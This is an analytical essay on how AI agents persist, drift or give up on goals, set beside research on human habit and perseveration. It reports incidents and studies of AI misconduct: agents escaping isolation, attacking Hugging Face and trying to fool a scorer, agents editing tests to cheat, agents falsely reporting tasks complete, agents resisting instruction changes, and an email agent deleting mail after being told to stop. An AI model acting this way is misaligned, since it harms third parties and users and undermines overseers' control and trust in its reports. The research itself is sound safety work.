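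Or the company could let the agent find out for itself, perhaps from a script in the project that deletes the changelog before every release. This is closer to what happens to the rat. But if the agent carries on, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have opened the script or may not have realised what the deletion implied.

Whichever test the company chose would need to start with a fresh context. An agent that can see twenty of its earlier entries may write another by continuing the pattern, as Gumaan's small models did with failed calls, and that would reveal little about what the agent learned in training. The useless action should also carry some penalty. Vaghi's patients with OCD had good reason to keep pressing a key when there was no penalty for doing so, and an agent may reasonably write a harmless entry just in case.

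### The experiment that nobody has run

Schulz and Scheuber sketch a devaluation experiment to test an agent for compulsivity. Experimenters would use reward to train the agent to give certain responses to certain cues, with each response earning a different outcome. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time. They would then devalue one outcome, either by telling both copies that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them. To match the rat experiment, that phase would have to leave out the trained response, or the agent would just be unlearning it. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback.

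If an agent kept working for the worthless outcome, three further results would help to explain why:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When is the agent insensitive? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which outcome each response earns? | Poorly | Yes |
| What happens if experimenters silence the pathway from cue to response? | It stays insensitive | It becomes sensitive again |

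The existing evidence from people partly supports both explanations. Patients' poor knowledge of the fruits fits weak goal-directed control, but in the shock experiment they became insensitive to devaluation only after further training, as we would expect from excess habit.

Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to the effect of silencing. Extrapolation from texts about how habits grow with practice could produce the pattern for excess habit in the first two rows, but it couldn't explain the effect of silencing, because silencing doesn't change the agent's input.

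The silencing prediction depends on what "weak" means, however. Schulz and Scheuber assume that the agent has a poor record of which response earns which outcome, so even with the habit silenced it would lack the information to withhold the right response. But an agent could have a good record that has too little influence on what it does. Silencing the habit would then restore its sensitivity, as excess habit also predicts, and the agent would pass the knowledge test too. Only the effect of training length would then distinguish the explanations.

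Silencing a habit pathway also requires locating it first. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, an early language model, appeared to plan using knowledge of the consequences of its choices, but nobody has identified a separate habit pathway in such a model.

An engineer can build one in. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave simulated characters a habit controller and a goal-directed controller, to make their daily lives more believable. The habit controller draws on a collection of 571 everyday habits and the cues that set them off. The other controller imagines what each possible action would lead to and scores the result. The character then takes the action with the highest total:

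total = goal weight × score of the imagined result + habit weight × strength of the habit

Stress raises the habit weight. If the result of a habitual action became worthless, the first term would fall but the second would not, so a character under enough stress would keep performing the action. Silencing the habit controller would make the character stop, but this would only confirm that the program works as Bao and colleagues designed it. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether training alone can produce a division between habitual and goal-directed control in an agent that nobody designed to have one.

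No published study since the start of 2025 appears to have run a devaluation test on a language-model agent. Some have come close:

- *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, switched the goals of agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. When switching alone caused an agent's stated goal to drift, the agent nearly always described a mixture of the old and new goals, such as balancing profits against low emissions. These agents had been given another goal to pursue, so the study didn't test whether they would drop an action because its result had become worthless.
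- *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed the layout of a grid without making it harder to cross, to see whether an agent still headed for its goal. The goal itself kept its value.
- *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze in which experimenters would reward or punish a model by directly altering its internal activity, with no feedback in words. They would then reverse the rewards, so that the model should learn to seek mould and avoid gold. The reversal comes with a new round of training, however, so a learner that only stores values could pass.

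Engineers could run a version of Schulz and Scheuber's experiment without the silencing. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length on an action that takes time or money, make the action's result worthless, and ask each copy what the action produces. If an agent stopped when told the result was worthless, but not when left to find out, it would mainly need its harness to keep an up-to-date list of which results the user still wants. If it carried on after being told, and could correctly say that the result was worthless, more reminders would probably not be enough. The developers would have to retrain it or have the harness remove the action.

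## When sticking with a goal is sensible

An agent should stop working toward a worthless result. But developers also want agents to finish long tasks, and most long tasks include stretches in which effort brings no reward. Healthy people face the same problem and tend to carry on, which is partly a mistake and partly useful.

### Staying with a half-full net

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) measured the tendency with a fishing game. In each round, 30 healthy people saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and chose one to add to a net. The net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again. People earned 25 pence for each full net and nothing for a partly filled one. The offers changed gradually from round to round, but sometimes one suddenly rose or fell by a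 large amount.

The researchers compared people's choices with those of a program that simulated possible future offers and picked the seafood likely to fill the net soonest. People generally stayed with their seafood longer than the program would have, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. The game shuffled the positions of the seafood in every round, so staying with crab often meant pressing a different button. This shows that people weren't just repeating a movement, as Luria's factory worker did.

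As the net filled, people also became less responsive to changes in the offers. A better offer of something else lost its influence faster than a collapse in the current offer did. In a separate session, the three creatures flashed up in random places and people had to click where each had been. They were more accurate for the creature they were collecting, and increasingly so the longer they had been collecting it. People with a larger accuracy advantage for that creature also tended to over-persist more (a correlation of 0.50). Holton and colleagues conclude that commitment works partly by narrowing attention, so that people pass up a better offer because they have hardly considered it. The correlation fits this explanation but can't show which causes which.

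### Brain damage that reduced over-commitment

Brain scans during the game showed that, between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with progress towards a full net. This link was stronger in people who over-persisted more. To find out whether over-persistence depends on the vmPFC, Holton's team gave the game to 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain.

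The vmPFC was the only region where damage reduced over-commitment. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients and did no worse than healthy people of a similar age. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they had not simply forgotten the goal or lost interest in it.

Milner's patients with dorsolateral damage, by contrast, held on to old rules too long in card sorting. Frontal damage can therefore make people hold on too long or let go more easily, depending on where the damage is and what the task requires.

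Five patients is a very small sample, and the fishing game penalised over-persistence. Damage to the vmPFC does harm in other tasks. *The Addict in Us all* describes a gambling task in which patients with this damage kept choosing card decks with large wins and even larger losses. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 such patients made less effort than other people when the reward went to someone else. Holton and colleagues suspect that concentrating on a chosen goal is usually an advantage outside the laboratory.

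### What a stable goal is good for

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026) describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and only then learned what each would require. They tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it. This suggests that over-persistence isn't due only to the sunk-cost fallacy, which is how economists often explain it. In that fallacy, people treat money or effort they can't recover as a reason to continue. Holton and colleagues suggest three ways in which a stable goal could help.

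One reason to stick with a goal is that it saves thinking. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day, and can ask a housemate to buy the pasta. The cook may still be flexible about how to carry out the plan. If the nearest shop has no pasta sheets, many people would drive to another shop before reconsidering the recipe.

A stable goal also protects a decision from temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward when both are far away, then change their minds when the smaller one is close. The cook might walk past a takeaway that evening and want it more than lasagne, but only while it is in sight. The evidence that goals suppress such temptations is fairly limited. In one study, people who had been thinking about studying were slower to recognise a word for a competing pleasure, such as "basketball".

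The third benefit is that a goal can keep someone working when the real reward is distant or vague. A person may take up football for the exercise and the company, but during the match they try to score. Wanting to be healthy wouldn't help them decide where to kick the ball. But a person can keep pursuing the concrete aim after it stops serving its purpose, as when a runner finishes a race on an injured leg.

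A person could get these benefits without being trapped by regularly checking progress on the current goal against a fixed standard, such as an average rate, and looking at alternatives only when progress falls short. Animals seem to use a similar rule when deciding whether to leave a feeding place. Such a rule would also explain why people in the fishing game still noticed when their own offer collapsed. A harness could apply it to an agent, which would use less computation than asking the model to reconsider the whole task at every step.

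### Momentum

In the fishing game, anyone who switched lost what they had collected. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that penalty in *Building momentum*. Their players collected cat, hat and car tokens and earned points for each set of seven. Players could switch between sets at any time and keep all their tokens. The odds of getting each token changed every 30 rounds. For example, trying for a cat might succeed 80% of the time and trying for a hat or car only 20%, until a different token became the easiest to get.

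Players preferred the set closest to completion even when a program that planned ahead would have chosen another set. They also returned to it after trying something else, which a simple reluctance to switch wouldn't explain. The preference weakened but didn't disappear when players were told the odds but not which token was the easy one.

Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum:

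momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress

Suppose a player has five cats and one hat when hats become the easy token:

| | Cats | Hats |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens still needed | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of a token in each round | 20% | 80% |
| Rounds needed, on average | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 |
| Momentum | 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11 |

The player would complete the hats sooner, but the cats have more momentum. The bias toward the cats is even stronger before the player has learned the new odds, because at the old rate of 80% the cats would have a momentum of 0.57.

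A learning program based on momentum predicted players' choices better than its rivals, though some rivals also reproduced the main patterns. To tell the programs apart, Aenugu and O'Doherty ran another experiment with sets of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either set, but has completed a larger share of the cars. The momentum program again fitted best, though it doesn't describe everyone. Among players who knew the odds, a simpler rule of finding the easy token and sticking with it described 42% better, and those players scored higher.

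Momentum takes little computation because it requires no planning. In simulations, it did almost as well as planning when the odds drifted gradually, but it fell behind when they suddenly reversed. "Sometimes having a cheap model is all you really need," Aenugu said in Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?*. Momentum would be a worse rule for agents whose tools can stop working from one call to the next.

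### Working out whether to stop

Suppose an agent has spent an hour trying to get data from an unreliable server. If it carries on, it will use further resources worth 2 and have a 30% chance of producing a full report worth 10. It could instead write a short report from the data it already has, which would be worth 2 after subtracting the resources used. It can't do both.

value of continuing = 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1

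value of switching = 2

The agent should switch, regardless of the hour it has already spent. Counting that hour as a loss of 5 would lower both options equally, to −4 for continuing and −3 for switching, so switching would still be better by 1. Past effort matters only through its effects on the future. It may have reduced the remaining work or shown how likely success is, but the estimates of 2 for the remaining work and 30% for the chance of success should already reflect that.

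Small changes to the situation can reverse the answer:

| What changes | Value of persisting | Value of switching now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | Switch |
| Switching costs 1.5 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Continue |
| The agent can still write the short report if the server fails | 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 | 2 | Continue |
| For 0.3, the agent can check whether the server has recovered | 2.7 | 2 | Check, then decide |

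In the last row, there is an even chance that the server has recovered. The agent's chance of success is 60% if it has and zero if it hasn't, which averages to the original 30%. After a good result, continuing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. After a bad one, the agent writes the short report, worth 2. The check is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 = 2.7. So an agent that tries a broken tool once more may be acting sensibly, as long as it uses the result.

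The difficult part in practice is estimating the 30%. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to estimate a coding agent's chance of failure from its last three actions and their results. If the estimate was too high, the monitor ended the run. They also worked out when such a monitor lowers the cost of each solved task:

share of running costs saved > monitor's cost as a share of running costs + share of successful runs ended by mistake

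When Claude Opus 5 acted as the monitor on one set of tasks, it saved 16% of the running costs. But the monitoring cost 45% of the original budget, and the monitor stopped about 4% of the runs that would have succeeded. As a result, each solved task cost about 35% more.

The small models cost far less to run. On another set of tasks, their main version lowered the cost of each solved task by 24%, but it ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, along with 30 of the 69 that would have failed. Total spending fell by about 45%. That might be a good bargain for someone with many interchangeable tasks and a limited budget, but it would be a bad one for someone who needed those 40 results. With the same agent on a different benchmark, the monitor let 99% of the successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failures.

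Predicting failure may be even harder in long research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether measures of an agent's uncertainty could predict it. Halfway through a task, no measure averaged more than 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early uncertainty is a poor guide to how the task will end.

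### Letting go and finding something else

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eric Klinger described giving up a goal as a process in which a person first tries harder, then becomes angry or downhearted, and eventually regains interest in other things. In 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues treated giving up an unreachable goal and taking up a new one as separate abilities, and found that both could be associated with greater wellbeing.

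Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite a meta-analysis in which people who found it easier to let go of goals reported less stress and fewer negative feelings. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms. This may be because depression leads people to give up goals they could still reach. These correlations don't show that giving up a goal makes anyone feel better or worse.

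Under-commitment and over-persistence can also occur in the same person. In an experiment the review describes, people with more apathy, which usually means a lack of motivation, were more likely to continue a sequence of actions for too long. They may have had trouble changing what they were doing, whether that meant starting or stopping.

An agent that abandons a goal also needs something else to do, and models may explore less than people when choosing it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and had to discover the recipes. People gradually explored the potions, although they earned nothing extra for learning the recipes. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had mastered or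 did surprisingly badly. Nobody told the models to give up a failing potion, so the experiment doesn't test disengagement itself, but it suggests that an agent freed from one goal won't necessarily look for a better one.

### Agents that drift from their goal

Agents can also hold a goal too weakly, which is one form of the goal drift that Arike and colleagues studied in *Technical Report* with simulated share portfolios. In one test, the agent had instructions to maximise profits but received news articles and emails from staff and investors in favour of cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages included a direct order to change its goal. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Their scores fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal, so much of the drift may have come from unclear instructions.

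In another test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Most of the models drifted more the longer they had spent on profit, and they were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the old ones. Arike and colleagues call both results drift, but they are almost opposites. The agent gave up its assigned goal too easily under pressure from emails, but it had trouble letting go of the temporary goal, which is closer to perseveration.

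The agents probably drifted because they were continuing a pattern in their context, as in Gumaan's experiments with failed calls. When Arike's team replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of random replies. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

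Newer models resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with a more explicit prompt, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed with its goal almost perfectly. But when other models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

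Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct or redirect them. But one of their tests suggests that, at least in a simple trading game, an agent can ignore persuasion and still accept a new instruction. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its standing instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT models, which had been among the best at resisting pressure, reliably adopted it at once.

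### Agents that finish too soon

The strongest recent evidence of early quitting comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a test of office work. In each of its 47 simulated cases, an agent had to help a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer would pay for a walker and then ordering one. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, with a limit of 150 actions.

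The agents left required work undone in 1,053 of the 1,974 runs. In 744 of those, the agent ended the case, and 219 reached the action limit. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit in its 87 incomplete runs, so allowing it more actions would probably not have helped.

These agents may have stopped for reasons other than giving up. Some seem to have thought they had finished. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed success, 233 came from runs in which the agent had not achieved everything required. Others may not have known what to do next. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route that worked, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. Telling an agent to persist would do little if it thinks the work is complete,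 and an agent that can't find a route needs a better plan as well as more effort.

### What a penalty on persistence would lose

Penalizing agents whenever they continue after a setback would discourage them from continuing for good reasons as well as bad ones, such as when Zhang's search agents kept using a tool they had judged useless. In the server example, suppose the agent's chance of success were 70% instead of 30%. Continuing would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and switching would still be worth 2. A penalty of 4 would reduce the value of continuing to 1, so the agent would learn to give up on a task it should finish.

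The penalty could also make agents less honest about their work. An agent can avoid it by declaring the task complete, and if the scoring system doesn't check that claim carefully, training will reward the false report. The agents in BABA-Bench already made many such claims. A penalty for sticking with a goal could also make an agent easier for outsiders to talk out of its assignment.

Developers could instead reward an agent for stopping or continuing when the evidence it had at the time supported that choice. They could build pairs of tasks that begin with the same number of failures. In one, an error message would show that the server had closed permanently, and in the other, that it would reopen in five minutes. An agent would earn full marks only by stopping in the first and trying again later in the second. Agents also need practice with tasks that nobody can complete, so that an honest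 report of failure is sometimes the best answer.

A second set of pairs could test whether the agent takes into account who is asking for the change. In one version of each pair, a stranger's email would urge the agent to abandon its goal, and in the other, the user would replace the goal. If training made the agent better at accepting the user's change but worse at resisting the stranger, the developers would know they had only weakened its commitment to its goals.

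## Agents given tasks that cannot be done

Whether an agent should persist usually depends on its chance of success. In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave many of its agents tasks they had no chance of completing as instructed. Hundreds of agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts of the incident came out in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The other account is a technical report by OpenAI itself.

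### What the agents had to do

The tasks came from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks built from real security flaws. In each task, an agent receives one known flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack on an isolated copy of the program. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret piece of text, called a flag. According to METR, agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

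Some flaws can't be turned into an attack, but it is often hard to tell which, and nobody knows exactly how many. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These figures measure different things, because an unsolved task may only be very hard, and a model may have "solved" an impossible one by reaching the flag through a different flaw, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for.

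The agents could probably have stopped, since when Wang and colleagues ran the test on other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs early after judging that a flaw was unusable. But METR's account of the instructions mentions no way to report a task as impossible, so an honest report would presumably have scored the same as any other failure.

METR also searched the records for agents that thought of alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. One noted that there was no user to notify.

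### What they did instead

On 8 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 eventually did so, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unsolvable tasks seem to have been the main reason agents looked for help. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its assigned flaw could never lead to the flag, and then asked the others for ideas.

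Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags were without using the flaws. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way, so they tried to make their results look legitimate. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, and others tried to alter their records or find out how the scorer worked. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find information about the scorer.

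METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to deceive the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. They hadn't needed one, because OpenAI was not running the check they expected and would have accepted the flags they already had.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour and concluded that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. These percentages are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the agents, and METR had no time to check the results carefully. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

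### How this differs from perseveration

Luria's two patients are a useful comparison:

| | Luria's patients | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| What they did when a response was wrong | Went back to the same movement or kind of drawing | Tried another method |
| Whether they knew | The factory worker did not notice; the second patient sometimes did | Many wrote that their task was impossible or the attack out of scope |
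| What they lost hold of | The current instruction | The limits on how to do the task |
| How far the behaviour spread | It stayed within a few movements or drawings | It reached other organisations' computers |

The agents managed the first two of the five steps in letting go of a goal. They noticed that the intended method wasn't working and often judged, probably correctly, that it never would. They could also withhold an action. One agent planned to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but didn't after another agent objected. They failed to release the goal, so they replaced each method they abandoned with another.

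The agents would therefore have scored as flexible on a set-shifting test. During the incident, they several times dropped an idea when the evidence went against it. When one agent apparently disabled itself in a risky experiment, others warned everyone not to repeat it. Agents first blamed a lack of memory for the unexplained resets of their machines, then abandoned this theory as counterexamples came in. Another agent cancelled an experiment on the scorer after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result.

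The card-sorting test can't detect a failure to give up, because every card has a correct place. An examiner could change this by answering "incorrect" to every sort after a certain point and allowing the person to hand back the deck. Someone with perseveration would keep sorting by the old rule. The July agents would probably have tried all three rules and then searched for the examiner's notes.

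OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and for an impossible task the useful answer was no. The agents pursued a passing score instead, so it is too simple to say that they kept their original goal. Some gave up even that score for a shared project, volunteering for experiments that would probably end their own runs but might help the other agents. One reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was "rational".

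A few agents did something that looks more like a compulsion. They deleted records of their actions even though they expected the scorer to read a different copy. But deleting them took little effort and might have helped, so these agents resemble the patients with OCD in Vaghi's experiment who kept pressing a key just in case.

### Giving a model a way to stop

The incident can't show what the same agents would have done if they could have reported that a task was impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this with coding agents. It took existing programming tasks and made the tests that check a solution contradict the written description. For example, if the description implied an answer of 4, an altered test might require 5. The agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

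On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test expected a wrong answer, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated much less often on short, self-contained problems, doing so in 2.9% of cases when one test expected a wrong answer.

These agents already had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the harness required them to continue for a fixed number of turns, and told them after each submission which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues then gave them a phrase they could submit to ask for human help, which ended the run immediately. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, cheating changed as follows:

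| | No way to end the run | Could ask for human help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller effect |

The agents' performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, so they rarely used the exit to avoid work they could do.

Ending the run also gave an agent fewer chances to cheat, which could explain part of the effect, though probably a small part. Across all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. A researcher could separate the two explanations by letting agents flag a task and then making them continue.

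The wording of the instructions mattered most on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems with contradictory tests when asked to pass all the tests without changing them, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the software tasks, a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. On those tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to end the run therefore made much more difference than telling it to stop.

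GPT-5 and o3 could stop when they had an accepted way to do it, which we would not expect in perseveration. Nothing prevented Luria's factory worker from stopping after one circle, so permission to stop would hardly have helped her. Permission to answer from memory also made little difference to most of the small search agents that Zhang's team tested. Having an accepted way to stop had only a weak effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation for every model.

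All of these models are old, but newer ones also respond to their instructions and harness. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tried to break into computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. These results don't show whether the model honestly reported failure instead, or which of the two, the instructions or the harness, made the difference.

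### What training rewards

If training gives credit only for finished tasks, it does not teach a model to stop when a task can't be done. OpenAI's report describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and the scoring system rewarded it. OpenAI had not meant to reward this, but its training runs were too large for it to make sure that every task could be solved in the intended way.

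A simple example shows why a workaround can become the best choice. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. An honest attempt passes half the time if the task is possible, and a workaround passes 10% of the time whether or not the task is possible. The table shows the average points for each choice. The last column shows what the averages would be if developers gave 1 point for correctly reporting that a task was impossible.

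| Agent's estimate that the task is impossible | Honest attempt | Workaround | Report, with no credit | Report, with credit if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the task is probably possible, an honest attempt is best under either system. When it is probably impossible and reports earn nothing, the workaround is best, even though it usually fails. Credit for a correct report makes reporting the better choice in that second case, but doesn't make it worthwhile to give up on a promising task. With these numbers, the agent would start reporting once it thought the chance that the task was impossible was above one third. Developers who wanted more persistence could give half a point for a correct report, which would raise the threshold to one half.

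To give models credit for recognising an impossible task, developers have to know which tasks are impossible. They can't learn this from a list of tasks that no model has solved, but they can create impossible tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did. OpenAI says it will train models to be more honest about possible failures and discourage them from exploiting weaknesses in scoring, but its list of changes doesn't specifically include this credit.

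The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The scoring system had rewarded some of this behaviour, so a causal link is plausible. But the model was presumably also becoming more capable, and there was no comparison run in which such behaviour went unrewarded. Developers could train two identical copies on the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks, and give only one credit for correct reports. If that copy cheated less on new kinds of impossible task, the reward would be the likely cause.

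### Differences between versions

Models from the same company can differ a great deal in how readily they give up. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes per task and solved 15 tasks. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes and solved seven. Wang and colleagues ran the newer model at a slightly lower reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference.

Many of Claude Opus 4.7's early verdicts that a task was impossible were probably wrong, because at least one model solved each of 239 tasks across all the experiments. It was therefore not necessarily better at recognising impossible tasks. An engineer who looked only at how quickly it stopped might think it had overcome task-fixation and miss that it was also abandoning work that could be done.

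OpenAI's models changed in a different way. The newer one was much better at hacking, but when it got the flag, it was less likely to have used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.4 retrieved the flag in 65 tasks and used another flaw in 11 of them (17%). GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 tasks and used another flaw in 90 (43%). In these cases, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it had decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for an entirely new way in.

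In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement. Task-fixation therefore doesn't simply rise or fall as models become more capable, so developers need to test each new version on both possible and impossible tasks.

### Is gambling a closer match?

Some gamblers bet more after losing, hoping to win the money back. This is called loss-chasing, and it resembles the July incident more closely than perseveration does. A gambler who is chasing losses may change methods, from cards to horses to slot machines, while keeping the same goal, and the risks may grow with each failure.

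OpenAI's figures seem to fit this pattern. Agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. But an agent that works longer also has more opportunities to find a message board. If it had a constant 1% chance of finding one each hour, it would have about a 40% chance of finding one within 50 hours, even if its failures had no effect on its willingness to take risks.

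Loss-chasing also depends on a past loss that the person wants to recover. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly considered what might still help them or the others pass. Some ended their own runs for the group's benefit, which is hard to describe as trying to recover a loss.

A researcher could test for loss-chasing by giving two copies of an agent the same impossible task, the same remaining budget and the same information about the chances of success. One copy's context would show a long series of earlier failures on unrelated tasks, and the other's would show successes. If the copy shown failures took greater risks, that would be some evidence of loss-chasing, although it might also be imitating descriptions of gamblers in its training text.

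Until someone finds such an effect, the best human comparison is probably ordinary cheating. For example, a misprint might make an exam question unanswerable. A student who will get no marks for pointing this out might look for the answer sheet instead, and may fully understand the question, the misprint and the rules. Treating this as cheating rather than as a disorder draws attention to how the exam is marked instead of to a fault in the student.

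### What "rigidity" would lead an engineer to get wrong

An engineer who thought the July agents were too rigid would probably encourage them to try something else, perhaps with an instruction like Ye's adaptive prompt. An agent with an impossible task might then switch sooner from the permitted method to a forbidden one. Extra tools or more randomness could have the same effect.

The engineer might also set up the wrong alarm. A loop detector like Howard's could miss an agent that rarely repeats itself but tries a new way to get into someone else's computer every few minutes.

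The incident suggests other remedies. Developers can check that tasks are solvable before using them, give agents a way to report the ones that aren't, and reward correct reports. They can also limit how long an agent works on a task that no model has solved. The harness must also block access to systems outside the task, because an agent may ignore the option to report, as Claude Opus 4.1 often did.

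An agent's written reasoning may be more useful for monitoring than a count of its repeated actions. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One useful warning sign would be an agent still working on a task an hour after writing that the task is impossible.

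## Carrying on after being told to stop

In February 2026, an AI agent kept working on a task after its user had told it to stop. Unlike the tasks OpenAI's agents kept working on, this was one the agent could easily complete. The user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat apps. She asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

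The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident and described her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

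Two things went wrong, possibly for unrelated reasons. The agent started deleting without approval, and Yue's messages then failed to end the run.

### How the rule went missing

Yue's instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a summary. She concluded that the summary had left out her instruction.

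Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

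The summary kept the rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Some of those 13 may have occurred because the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

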